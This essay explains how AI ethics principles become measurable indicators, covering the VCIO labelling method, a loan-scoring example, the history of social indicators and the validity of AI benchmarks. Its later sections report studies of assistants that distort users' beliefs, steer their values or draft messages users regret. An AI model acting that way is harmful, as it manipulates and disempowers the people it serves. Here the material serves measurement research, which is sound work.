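# Turning AI ethics principles into measurable indicators, and what gets lost

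## How an AI ethics principle becomes a number

AI ethics principles are broad statements of what artificial intelligence systems, or the organizations that build and use them, should respect. Common examples are fairness, transparency, privacy and human dignity. Governments, companies, universities and charities have published hundreds of lists of these principles, most since 2016 and mostly without legal force. The principles are hard to check because nobody can tell how fair a piece of software is just by looking at it. Many organizations therefore try to operationalize their principles, which means turning each one into something that people can observe and score. The result is an indicator, a defined quantity or graded item that shows how far a system or a company meets the principle. Audits, product labels and public rankings all depend on indicators, but the people who work on them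 disagree about how much of the original principle they capture.

### Shared words, different requirements

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published the best-known survey of these lists in 2019. They collected 84 documents and sorted what they found into eleven principles: transparency, justice, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, dignity, sustainability and solidarity. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) reports that transparency appeared in 86 percent of these documents, justice in 81 percent, non-maleficence and responsibility in 71 percent each, privacy in 56 percent and sustainability in 16 percent. No principle appeared in all 84, and the 2019 survey found "substantive divergence" in how the documents defined the principles they shared.

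*AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a follow-up for the Council of Europe, sorted 116 documents under the same eleven headings. Transparency came up in 101 of them, but there was little agreement on what it meant. Some documents recommended that developers publish source code, others the underlying databases. Private companies tended to treat transparency as a technical matter of explaining a model's outputs, while data protection authorities stressed audits. Dignity came up in 20 documents, none of which defined it.

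The differences can amount to flat contradiction, and Corrêa and colleagues give privacy as an example. On their reading, a 2018 Chinese white paper allows collecting data beyond what people have consented to, and does not treat this as conflicting with privacy. An Indian strategy paper calls for making the public aware enough of data collection to give effective consent. An indicator that counted valid consents would fit the Indian paper's view of privacy but not the Chinese paper's.

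The number of principles depends on who sorts them. Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and identified at least 17. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* compares reviews and finds that justice and fairness is the only principle they all count as core. Few of the documents offer engineers much help. Thilo Hagendorff reviewed 21 and found that only 9 percent proposed technical ways of carrying out their own principles.

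### From a value to graded answers

*From Principles to Practice* (2020), by the AI Ethics Impact Group, sets out one of the more detailed methods for turning a principle into a number. The Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, included computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists, Hagendorff among them. Its method is called VCIO, after its four levels. Values are general ethical concerns such as justice or transparency, which most guidelines would call principles. Criteria define when a system fulfills or violates a value. Indicators are questions used to judge whether a system meets a criterion, since people usually cannot see this directly. Observables are the graded answers to those questions.

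No level follows logically from the one above it. To show why, the Group borrows an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, one of its members. Everyone wants the local lake to be sustainable and agrees that this has to do with water quality. People who drink from the lake want very little phosphate in it, but people who fish there want more, because so little is worse for the fish. The same phosphate reading can therefore be good for one group and bad for the other, even though both want a sustainable lake. The Group concludes that choosing criteria, indicators and observables is as much an ethical decision as choosing the values, and that people have to argue for each choice.

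Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants. The questions and graded answers in this example come from the Group's table for transparency.

The bank must first define transparency. For its rating, the Group takes it to mean that people can explain and interpret the system, including the model and the data behind it. This reading is defensible but fairly narrow. Ienca and Vayena found that in many documents, especially those from governments and NGOs, transparency also covers openness about the people around the system, including rules against conflicts of interest. If the bank owned an undisclosed stake in the credit bureau that supplies its applicants' payment histories, its transparency rating would not fall.

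Three criteria come next: disclosure of where the data come from, disclosure of the model's properties, and accessibility. The Group could have chosen others. *From principles to practice*, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's web summary for general readers, gives a different example of a transparency requirement, informing all affected parties about the system's use. The Group's table doesn't include quite that requirement, so the bank could score well even if an applicant never learned that a model was involved.

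Twelve questions serve as indicators for the three criteria. They cover documentation, testing, inspection, intelligibility and access, but none is about whether an applicant finds out why the bank turned her down. The closest is whether it is clear which data the system uses, and the best answer to it applies only to systems where this is clear in the individual case. She could know that the model used her income, postcode and payment history without knowing which of them led to the rejection.

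Four of the twelve questions are enough to show how the grading works. The Group left it to all stakeholders to negotiate which answer earns which letter, so the letters here are only illustrative.

| Question | Graded answers, best to worst (abridged) | The bank's situation | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the origin of the data documented? | Full logging with version control; logging by an intermediary such as a data supplier; no logging | Logs everything itself | A |
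| Can people inspect the model well enough to find its weaknesses? | Easily; only certain people, because of non-disclosure terms; no | The model is a short table of points, easy to check | A |
| Are the explanations intelligible to their intended readers? | Yes, tested with those readers; readers can ask or complain if they do not understand; no | Applicants can write in and ask | B |
| Who has access to information about the data and the model? | Everyone; all people directly affected; only regulators, watchdogs, researchers and courts; nobody | Regulators and courts | E |

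The question about explanations uses a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for what one wants to know. It is meant to establish whether applicants understand the explanation, but the bank earns its B because they can write in when they don't. An auditor can confirm in five minutes that a contact address exists, whereas finding out whether people understand takes a study with real applicants, which the Group does ask for at the top grade. Many indicators likewise measure what is easy to verify, and once the result is a letter grade, readers can no longer see the gap between what was measured and the real question.

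### From graded answers to one rating

The Group wanted to print the results on a label modeled on the European Union's energy label for household appliances. The label would show one letter for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The scale would have five to seven steps, with A for complete or nearly complete fulfillment. This requires combining the bank's four letters into one, and the Group describes two ways to do so.

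One way to combine the ratings is to average them, as schools do with marks. If A counts as 1 and G as 7, the bank scores (1 + 1 + 2 + 5) / 4 = 2.25, which rounds to a B. The other way is to set minimum requirements, as water inspectors do. A lake with too much phosphate gets a poor rating however good its salt level is. Under that rule, the same answers give the bank an E, because its overall rating is its lowest one.

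The Group recommends minimum requirements because it considers all the indicators necessary, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. Its example is a system whose makers check for bias but do nothing about what they find, which is no better than not checking. The argument is good if every indicator really is necessary, but people would have to negotiate that too, and a bank with a simple, well-documented model might fairly object to getting the same E as a lender that documents nothing. The Group also concedes that once the bank has its E, improving its explanations from B to A doesn't change the label, so the bank has little reason to improve them. The Group suggests, as one remedy, adding a plus sign for systems with some higher-rated indicators.

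To decide from these letters whether the bank may use the model, someone has to set a threshold, the value of an indicator at which a system or company passes or fails. The Group keeps this decision separate from the rating, so a system's letters stay the same across uses and only the required letters change. It sorts uses on a grid with two axes: how much harm the system could do, and how dependent people are on its decision. Dependence is based on whether a person stands between the output and the action, whether people can switch to another system, and whether they can challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm would sit low on the grid when it picks clothing advertisements and high when it controls access to medicines. The grid has five classes, from class 0, which needs no rating, to class 4, where the Group thinks regulators should prohibit AI systems.

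Regulators would assign the classes. The Group mentions the financial market as a place where people may be unable to opt out without social repercussions, so a loan scorer would probably fall in a middle or higher class. Suppose a regulator puts it in class 2 and adopts a condition the Group suggests for that class, at least a B on every value. The bank passes on transparency if the regulator averages the answers, but fails if the regulator uses minimum requirements. A customer would see the letter on the label but couldn't tell that the rule for combining answers had determined it.

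All of this was a proposal. The Bertelsmann Stiftung wrote at the time that the tools "have yet to be tested in practice", and the Group said its own tables were neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct use. The categories have also changed since. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, in *Implementing AI Ethics* (2025), compare the original with a 2022 revision that lists five values, with fairness in place of justice and no separate entry for environmental sustainability. Their own version adds a level of principles between values and criteria, and transparency becomes a principle that serves two values, understanding and justice. They developed their indicators for a robot that surveys radiological hazards, tried them on a face-swapping program, and argue that any such set needs adapting to each case. That is sensible, but it creates a problem for a label, because if a bank and a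 hospital answer different questions, their B ratings are hard to compare, and easy comparison was much of the reason for having a label.

### Whether the letter means what it appears to mean

The loan example raises a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. One could test this by asking refused applicants at several banks to explain the decision in their own words. If applicants at banks with an A did no better than applicants at banks with an E, the grade might be measuring the quality of the paperwork, but it would not be measuring what most people mean by transparency.

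The test assumes that the purpose of transparency is understanding, and *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, by the philosopher Cansu Canca (2020), gives some support for this. Canca separates core principles such as autonomy and justice, which matter for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which matter because they protect the core. Transparency is instrumental, valuable because it lets people understand, engage with and audit the systems that affect them. On her account, explainability is crucial for a system that helps judges set bail but unnecessary for one that manages a car's energy use. If she is right, the bank's letter grade measures a means of protecting core principles. It doesn't show whether any applicant has used the information to correct a mistake in her file, or whether anyone has used it to catch the bank discriminating. A different means, such as a quick human review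 of every refusal, might protect applicants better without changing the transparency rating.

Measuring transparency gets harder once the rating has consequences. The bank's board might adopt a target, a value of an indicator that someone has promised or been told to reach, such as a B for transparency by next year. A consumer group might publish a scorecard, a set of grades or ranks for companies, AI models or governments built from several indicators, with the bank near the bottom. Under minimum requirements, the bank can see from the table that the easiest way to raise its rating is to upload a long technical file on its data and model to a public web page. Everyone now has access, so the E for access becomes an A and the overall rating rises from E to B, but applicants understand no more than they did before. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation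 that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are judged by it. An A for access might have been a decent sign, before the target, that a bank wanted its customers to understand what it was doing, but afterwards it could equally mean that the bank only wanted a better rating.

### Earlier attempts, and three views

Other fields used this kind of measurement long before AI did. In the 1960s and 1970s, social scientists and governments developed social indicators, statistics meant to track the condition of a society as economic statistics track its output. The United Nations' Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ran from 2000 to 2015, had official indicators for aims such as reducing extreme poverty and child deaths. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which replaced them and run to 2030, have indicators for a much wider range of aims, from ending hunger to improving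 public institutions.

People who have thought about these efforts tend to hold one of three views. Some think principles need indicators, because a promise of fairness that nobody can check commits a company to very little. Others accept that indicators lose part of a principle's meaning, but they blame poor measurement and expect better data, better-tested proxies and wider consultation to repair most of the damage. A third group thinks measuring a principle changes it, because people who are held accountable for a number eventually use the principle's name to mean that number.

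## The view that principles need indicators

People who hold this view usually start by pointing out that principles are easy to adopt. A company can publish a commitment to fairness and carry on as before unless someone can show that it has broken the commitment. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology at Oxford, made the best-known version of this complaint in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He compared AI development with medicine because many lists of AI principles resemble those of medical ethics. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients duties that courts will enforce. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of applying principles to cases, and licensing boards that can end a career. Mittelstadt thought AI developers had little of this, so their agreement on principles was a poor guide to how they would behave.

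His proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but he did not argue for scores. He also warned that words like fairness and dignity hide political disagreements that no technical fix will settle. Advocates of indicators accept his premise and add that the missing check should be something people can observe and grade.

### Three arguments for a number

Advocates argue most directly that a promise isn't binding if nobody can check whether it has been kept. Suppose the bank with the loan model says that the model is fair. A refused applicant can't tell from her own refusal whether the model treats people like her worse than others, and neither can a judge who reads only her file. Any such pattern would show up in refusal rates across thousands of applicants. Advocates can therefore grant that courts and inspectors check plenty of promises without statistics, and still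 hold that a promise of fairness needs them. By adopting an indicator, the bank also commits in advance to what would count as failing, which makes it harder to redefine fairness once the results are in. The indicator doesn't have to be a percentage, and the graded answers of the VCIO model would be enough.

Advocates also expect comparison to put pressure on the worst performers. If 60 percent of the applicants a bank refuses understand why, it is hard to know whether that figure is normal or unacceptably low. Once five banks publish the same figure, customers, investors and regulators can ask the worst of them to explain its result. The publishers of the AI Safety Index, a scorecard for AI companies, count on this kind of pressure. For the banks, this pressure depends on all five measuring the same thing, and on the results getting attention from people whose opinion matters to the worst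 bank.

The remaining argument is that demanding a number leads people to develop the data and methods for it. Agencies rarely collect figures that nobody has asked for, and few people ask for a figure when no method exists to produce it. In 1968 Wilbur Cohen, a senior official at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), complained that government statistics recorded "how many doctors there are, but not how much illness they cure". On this argument, a missing figure is a reason to insist on the indicator rather than drop it. UN statisticians later faced the same situation with the SDGs, since many of the indicators had no agreed method at the start.

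### The social indicators movement

Cohen was one of many officials and academics who campaigned for social indicators. In *Social Indicators and Quality of Life Research*, Noll traces their movement to a NASA project in the early 1960s. Researchers tried to find out how the space program was affecting American society, but found that they lacked the data and the concepts to do so. Raymond Bauer of Harvard, who directed the project, edited the resulting book, *Social Indicators* (1966). He defined indicators as evidence that lets people "assess where we stand and are going with respect to our values and goals". People who develop AI indicators now want something close to this.

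Albert Biderman, a contributor to Bauer's book, tested how far existing statistics could do this. According to Genevieve Knezo's *Social Indicators* (1973), a review for members of Congress, he took 81 national goals that a presidential commission had set out in 1960 and looked for matching data in the government's two main statistical compendiums. He found data for only 59 percent, so nobody could use these compendiums to check progress on the rest. All five education goals had data, as did all nine goals for economic growth and all ten for health. Only three of the 13 goals for the arts, sciences and technology did, and goals about democracy and the status of the individual were also poorly covered.

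The movement's supporters argued that the country needed better measures of social conditions. President Lyndon Johnson asked HEW in 1966 to develop social statistics, telling Congress that "with these yardsticks, we can better measure the distance we have come". Senator Walter Mondale complained that people tackling social problems had relied mostly on "hunch, intuition, and good intentions". The economist Mancur Olson said that national income statistics "leave out most of the things that make life worth living", such as children's learning and political liberties. Cohen was amazed that the country spent billions of dollars a year on schools without measuring what students learned.

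Advocates of social indicators saw economists as a model and, to some extent, as rivals. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998) describes how much prestige economists gained from the 1964 tax cut, whose effects they seemed to have predicted correctly. Economists had a Council of Economic Advisers in the White House and an annual economic report, and Mondale wanted the same for social policy. A bill first introduced in the Senate in 1967, which he later sponsored, would have created a Council of Social Advisers and required the president to report every year on subjects such as health, education, alienation and political participation. The sponsors soon found that Americans disagreed about what society should aim for, a problem economists had mostly avoided, so they added a commission on national goals to the bill. The Senate passed the bill in 1970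 and again in 1972, but the House took no action.

HEW meanwhile produced a trial version of the annual report. Olson directed the work, and the department released *Toward a Social Report* in January 1969, on the last day of Johnson's presidency. Olson required an indicator to measure welfare directly, so that people were better off if it moved in the right direction and other things stayed equal. The number of doctors or police officers therefore did not qualify, but rates of illness or crime could. The report covered seven areas, from health to alienation, in 101 pages, and it listed missing data as much as it described the country. The sociologist Karl Taeuber (1970), in a review with the same title, called it "a brief for its own brand of social indicators".

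Other governments took up the idea quickly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, started a program in 1970. Its members agreed on a list of 24 shared social concerns and divided the work of devising measures among themselves. The UN commissioned a far more ambitious system of social and demographic statistics from the economist Richard Stone. In the United States, the National Science Foundation expected to spend almost $5 million on social indicators research in the 1973 fiscal year.

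Some of the movement's leading researchers opposed its main political project, a Council of Social Advisers. Eleanor Bernert Sheldon, president of the Social Science Research Council from 1972 to 1979, thought it premature. She argued that social goals were more ambiguous than economic ones, and that researchers understood social problems less well and had no theory as developed as economics. She thought they should collect better data before generalizing. Her research council argued against even an annual social report.

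The government published three large volumes, all called *Social Indicators*, between 1974 and 1981. According to Cobb and Rixford, political pressure within the Nixon administration turned them into neutral chartbooks, with hundreds of graphs and no interpretation. In 1975, Caplan and Barton surveyed 270 senior federal executives about the first volume and found that at most 4 percent had used it in their work and only 22 percent were aware of it. The series ended with the third volume. The center that Sheldon's council had set up in Washington to coordinate research closed in the 1980s, and the OECD's program ended in 1986.

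### What the participants blamed

Eleven people who had worked on social indicators contributed to *Whatever Happened to Social Indicators?* (Andrews, Bulmer and colleagues, 1989), a *Journal of Public Policy* symposium on what had gone wrong in the field. Some of them did not accept that anything had gone wrong.

In *Problems of Theory and Measurement* (1989), Martin Bulmer wrote that social indicators had not lived up to expectations. Economic indicators fit into the concepts of economic theory, he wrote, but nobody had managed to build "precise, concise and evaluatively neutral measures" of society. Cobb and Rixford's list of explanations, compiled partly from the symposium, includes two related ones. Researchers had no common unit like money in which to add up health, safety and schooling, and no agreed way to judge whether a trend was good or bad. Denis Johnston, who had overseen the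 second and third federal volumes and also wrote for the symposium, had already noted in 1987 that descriptive statistics were weak at explaining anything.

Other explanations concerned money and politics more. The encyclopedia article *Social Indicators*, which draws on several of the 1989 papers, gives most weight to conservative governments that relied less on social data and to budget deficits that made research easy to cut. It adds that people had too simple a view of how knowledge affects policy, so indicators looked useless when decisions did not follow from them. In *Whatever Happened, Indeed!*, Abbott Ferriss (1989) compared the field to a child thrown into the water to learn to swim without the safety rope of adequate federal or private funding, and added that it did swim.

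The lack of theory cannot be the whole reason the American reports stopped. Britain, France, West Germany and the Netherlands all established regular social reports, although their researchers had no better theory and no common unit either. The symposium's German paper, *Social indicators and social reporting in Germany* (1989), describes much of the 1970s research as successful and credits it with a strong influence on official reporting. Cobb and Rixford, citing Noll and Wolfgang Zapf, mention that the European countries had governments inclined to intervene, explicit welfare policies and innovative statistical agencies. Those governments had a use for the reports, or were at least willing to fund them. Theory may still affect whether officials can work out from a report what to do.

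### Lessons from 1998

Cobb and Rixford thought it mattered a great deal. They worked at Redefining Progress, a San Francisco organization that promoted an alternative to gross domestic product, so they wanted indicators to succeed. Their history of indicators runs from the prison reformers of the 1810s to the local indicator projects of the 1990s, and they drew twelve lessons from it.

Roughly half the lessons are about making a good indicator. People should define what they want to measure before they count it, admit the values behind the choice, and not confuse the number with what it measures. Census takers in 1930 sorted Americans into seven employment categories without first defining unemployment. Some categories mixed people with jobs and people without, which spoiled the data as a benchmark just as the Depression was getting worse. Cobb and Rixford also favored short lists. Oregon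 began a set of benchmarks with 158 indicators, expanded it to 272, and then cut it to 92 to make it more useful.

Their other lessons concern why good figures so often change nothing. They reject the slogan "What gets measured gets done". Researchers in the 1970s showed a link between noise and stress, and governments did little about noise. Legislators passed water pollution laws in the same period largely because people had seen photographs of dead fish, not because anyone had good measurements of water quality. (Their smoking example is weaker. They say that statistical evidence from the 1950s onward led to no significant action until a general campaign against drugs, but Congress required warning labels in 1965 and banned broadcast cigarette advertising in 1970, after a Surgeon General's report that relied heavily on such evidence.)

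Cobb and Rixford suggest two remedies. The first is to measure causes as well as conditions. In the nineteenth century, the French physician Louis-René Villermé and the English statistician William Farr found that people in poor districts died at higher rates than people in rich ones, even after allowing for other factors. This undermined the belief that bad air was the main threat to health and gave reformers an argument for raising incomes. The second remedy is to give the figures to people who control the relevant resources. Santa Monica, California, found that only 15 percent of its municipal vehicles ran on reduced-emission fuels and adopted a plan to reach 75 percent by 2000. Cobb and Rixford call this a success, but they were writing in 1998, before the deadline, so they could show only that the city had made a commitment it had the power to keep.

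### How the three arguments fare

The history only partly supports the argument about checkable promises. Biderman's exercise shows how much a government can promise without its statistics showing whether it has delivered. But filling the gaps in those statistics did not bind the government to anything, because it had not promised to reach any particular value. The federal volumes reported how crime or housing had changed, and readers had to decide for themselves whether anyone had failed. Santa Monica had a figure, a target and control over the vehicles, and it is the clearest case in Cobb and Rixford's history of an indicator tied to a commitment. A fairness statistic that an AI company publishes without a target is closer to those in the federal volumes.

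The political scientist Peter Henriot saw part of the problem in 1970. He argued that Chicago officials chose sites for public housing in response to political pressure against dispersing it, and that no amount of information about social costs was likely to have changed their minds. An advocate of indicators could answer that such information at least lets voters blame the right people. That is reasonable, but it makes an indicator's effect depend on the voters, and in Chicago the pressure against dispersal was itself political.

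The movement was a poor test of the argument from comparison because its main product was the time series, which compares a country with its own past rather than with other countries. There were exceptions, such as a study published by the Midwest Research Institute in 1969 that ranked American states by quality of life. Neither Knezo nor Cobb and Rixford say whether any low-ranked state responded to it. International goals and company scorecards, which identify poor performers, provide better evidence on whether scores change conduct.

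The claim that demand creates data and methods is the best supported, and crime statistics are the clearest example. The FBI's Crime Index counted offenses reported to the police, so it could change even when crime did not. If more households bought insurance, for example, more of them would report thefts, and the index could rise. In the 1960s a presidential commission on crime began asking samples of the public whether they had been victims. These surveys generally found at least twice as much victimization as the police had recorded, and also showed the victims' age, sex, race and income. Respondents forget things too, so Cobb and Rixford advise against treating either source as the true crime rate. Still, having both is much better than having only the index, because the difference between them helps show how much crime people don't report.

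The national victimization survey and the American Housing Survey both continued after the movement ended, and Cobb and Rixford give the movement part of the credit for their existence. The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their lives and attitudes since the 1970s, came out of the same period. So did much of the research on quality of life, in which people rate their own happiness or satisfaction. Researchers found that these ratings do not simply follow income or housing conditions, and many concluded that governments should track both the ratings and the material conditions. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because statistical agencies were growing, survey methods were improving, and the crime commission had its own reasons to want better figures. Still, people in the movement had identified gaps in the data and argued for filling them.

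Demand for a figure did not produce good methods straight away. The 1930 census shows that officials under pressure for a figure can collect one that means very little. Later that decade, the government developed a standard measure of unemployment and began collecting it through surveys. The failed count was part of a process that eventually worked, but it left officials without a reliable figure when they badly needed one.

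### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the movement say critics have judged it by the wrong standard. They see the main purpose of social indicators as public enlightenment, which means describing and explaining trends and drawing attention to problems. Indicators would then influence policy slowly and indirectly, and a survey of who had read a government chartbook would miss most of that influence. Caplan and Barton's results give this view some support. Almost none of the executives had used the 1973 volume, but more than a third reported using social indicator data from other sources in policy matters. They had less need of the volume because the same or better data were available elsewhere.

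Defenders can also point to the later history of social indicators. Noll described the field as well established in many countries by the start of the twenty-first century, with its own journals, professional societies and university courses. In *Social Indicators and Public Policy in the Age of Devolution*, Brown and Corbett (1997) saw social indicators regaining importance as policy tools in the United States.

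The reply is more persuasive about the data than about the politics. Enlightenment had been one of the movement's aims from early on, so defenders did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. But Johnson and Mondale had promised more. They wanted a president who would plan with the figures and a Congress that would act on them, and in the United States that mostly did not happen. Enlightenment is also a very easy standard to meet, since almost any published statistic informs somebody. Sheldon's strategy of building the data first may have been scientifically right but politically harmful to the movement, because the Senate was ready to create a Council of Social Advisers in 1970 and by the early 1980s the government was cutting its statistics. Defenders of AI indicators who rely on this history should expect a similar delay. Researchers may get much better at measuring fairness years before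 any bank has to change a loan decision as a result.

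## The view that better measurement can repair the losses

Researchers already know a good deal about how to build better measures of principles like fairness, because psychologists and political scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can see directly, such as intelligence, ideology and democracy. Some AI researchers want their field to borrow these methods. They think that when an indicator misses most of what people mean by fairness, its makers have usually skipped a step that they could still complete.

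Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give an example from American health care. Some providers used software to select the patients who most needed extra care, and the software predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach argue that developers who distinguish need from cost, and check whether cost tracks need, can catch this kind of error before it harms anyone.

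### From a loose idea to a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of measurement, following a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Researchers start with a background concept, everything that people mean by a word. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, and apply the instrument to get scores. They should check the results at every stage and go back when something is wrong.

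Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring how often a language model produces text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it, which is too much to measure. Researchers might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list patterns that a reader could recognize, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. To complete the definition, they would also decide how to combine the patterns, for instance by adding up how often each one occurs. The main danger at this stage is leaving something out. A list of insults would miss the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational", which sounds like praise to many people outside the group.

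The instrument is whatever people use to do the counting, such as trained readers, written guidelines and software. Vague guidelines can make the count inaccurate, and so can a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a failure in tests of AI agents, where programs that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks.

A good instrument can still produce misleading scores if researchers apply it to the wrong sample. Text from ordinary conversations shows what a typical user is likely to see, but researchers can learn little from it about what the model will write for someone trying to provoke it.

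Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Both come with a general definition of a stereotype, but neither explains how to recognize one in a text. The crowdworkers who helped build the tests had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalization can be a stereotype. If they decided differently, the scores mix several ideas of stereotyping in unknown proportions.

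### Testing an indicator of user autonomy

Jacobs and Wallach collected seven tests of construct validity from political science, education and psychology. Autonomy is a good principle to try them on, because many AI guidelines include it and few people agree on what it requires of a chatbot. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides an indicator for a very similar concept, agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment".

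They chose six behaviors that might help an assistant support this capacity: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behavior. In the messages about important decisions, the user asks the assistant to make a major life choice and promises to act on the answer. A second model scored replies from 25 assistants, starting each reply at ten points and deducting points for each fault. Average scores ranged from 24 percent for clarifying questions to 42 percent for respecting values.

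Before testing a measure's validity, Jacobs and Wallach ask whether it is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when nothing has changed. They mention an experienced New York teacher whose rating went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. HumanAgencyBench is much more reliable. Rewording the marking instructions hardly changed the marks, with agreement of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and agreement between pairs of AI markers ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. Human markers were less consistent. When Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people mark a sample of replies, a typical person's marks agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32, while the AI marker agreed with the human average at 0.58. These results are somewhat reassuring, but Caban warns that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted signal, and AI markers with similar training may share one idea of autonomy.

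Face validity, the simplest of the seven tests, is whether the results look plausible. Most people would accept that an assistant supports a user's autonomy by correcting a false belief before he acts on it. HumanAgencyBench rewards an assistant for refusing to be a lonely user's companion, and fewer people would accept that this supports his autonomy. Sturgeon and colleagues admit that one could argue the opposite.

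An indicator has content validity if it includes everything that belongs to the concept, excludes everything else, and combines the parts sensibly. HumanAgencyBench has clear gaps. Each test is a single message and reply, so it can't detect dependence that builds up over months. The tests for respecting users' values use unusual ones, such as a fondness for palindromes, because Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to avoid political and religious disputes. An assistant could do well on these tests and still push its users toward one side on abortion. Combining the parts is also difficult, because an overall score is reasonable only if good tutoring can make up for steering people away from what they care about. Anthropic's models, for example, did best overall but worst on respecting users' values, averaging 25 percent compared with 56 percent for Meta's.

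To check convergent validity, researchers compare an indicator with other measures of the same thing. HumanAgencyBench could be compared with *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, on how likely each was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. If both measures work, models that score well on HumanAgencyBench should have fewer conversations rated likely to cause distortion. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, though, because the definitions differ. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count deference as a loss in itself, since people sometimes choose to defer, but HumanAgencyBench penalizes an assistant for making an important decision even when the user has asked it to.

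Discriminant validity is the opposite check, that an indicator doesn't follow something it isn't supposed to measure. One worry is that HumanAgencyBench partly measures obedience. Models from xAI did well on the four behaviors that mostly fit with following instructions, and worst on the two that most require resisting the user. An indicator of autonomy also shouldn't just measure user satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them, so a company that used these ratings as a proxy for autonomy could reward conversations that threaten it.

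An indicator has predictive validity if it forecasts something outside itself. For example, if a score for encouraging learning has predictive validity, students who use a high-scoring assistant should do better in an exam they take without the assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomized trials in education to test for such effects. Indicators could also be tested on whether they predict regret. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later said things like "it wasn't me".

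Hypothesis validity is close to this, and Jacobs and Wallach concede that the line between them is blurry. It requires that scores support what researchers already have good reason to believe, for example that vulnerable users are at greater risk of losing control to an assistant. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the potential for disempowerment mostly rose with vulnerability and similar risk factors, which counts in favor of their measure. A simple test for HumanAgencyBench would be to set up the same model as a tutor and as a quick answering service, and see whether the tutor scores higher for encouraging learning.

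The last test, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the scores. If a developer trained its assistant to do well on HumanAgencyBench, an experienced user who wanted a quick draft might have to answer questions first. Sturgeon and colleagues foresee such problems and sensibly discourage anyone from treating the result as "a score to be maximized", but they have no way to enforce this advice.

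None of these tests has a pass mark. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes it as an argument built up from several kinds of evidence. By that standard, HumanAgencyBench is a fairly reliable measure of something related to autonomy, but its link to what happens in users' lives still needs testing.

### How often researchers take the steps

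*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on current practice. It reviews benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare language models. The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

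Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure. That is better than one might expect from Wallach and colleagues' complaint, but a paper can offer a definition, as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs do, without connecting it to anything observable. Bean and colleagues judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested, often including those in alignment benchmarks, such as tests of "harmlessness".

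Researchers were less careful about checking their results. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the others can't easily tell a real difference from luck. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to appeared in 53.4 percent of the papers, and 35.2 percent compared it with other benchmarks for similar things. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3 percent of cases, researchers took all their test items from data that were easy to get.

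These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read a sample of 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and most of the papers it covered concerned skills such as reasoning or coding rather than ethical principles. Still, it supports the claim that researchers skip steps. Some of these steps are quick, such as reporting the uncertainty of a score, which takes an afternoon.

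Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations include defining the concept precisely, sampling tasks properly and analyzing errors. They apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and find it generally valid as a measure of how well models solve such questions. Problems arise when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Sometimes, then, the right repair is to claim less. The bank in the loan example could more accurately call its transparency grade a documentation grade, but it would then have no grade for transparency.

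### Attempts at the whole procedure

Researchers often skip defining a concept because it takes a lot of work. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could reduce that work by drafting definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. For each concept, an expert compared two AI drafts with a version based on an earlier academic paper, which took about 15 hours to produce. The results were mixed. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got 1 out of 5 for clarity, while one AI draft on empathy got a 4.

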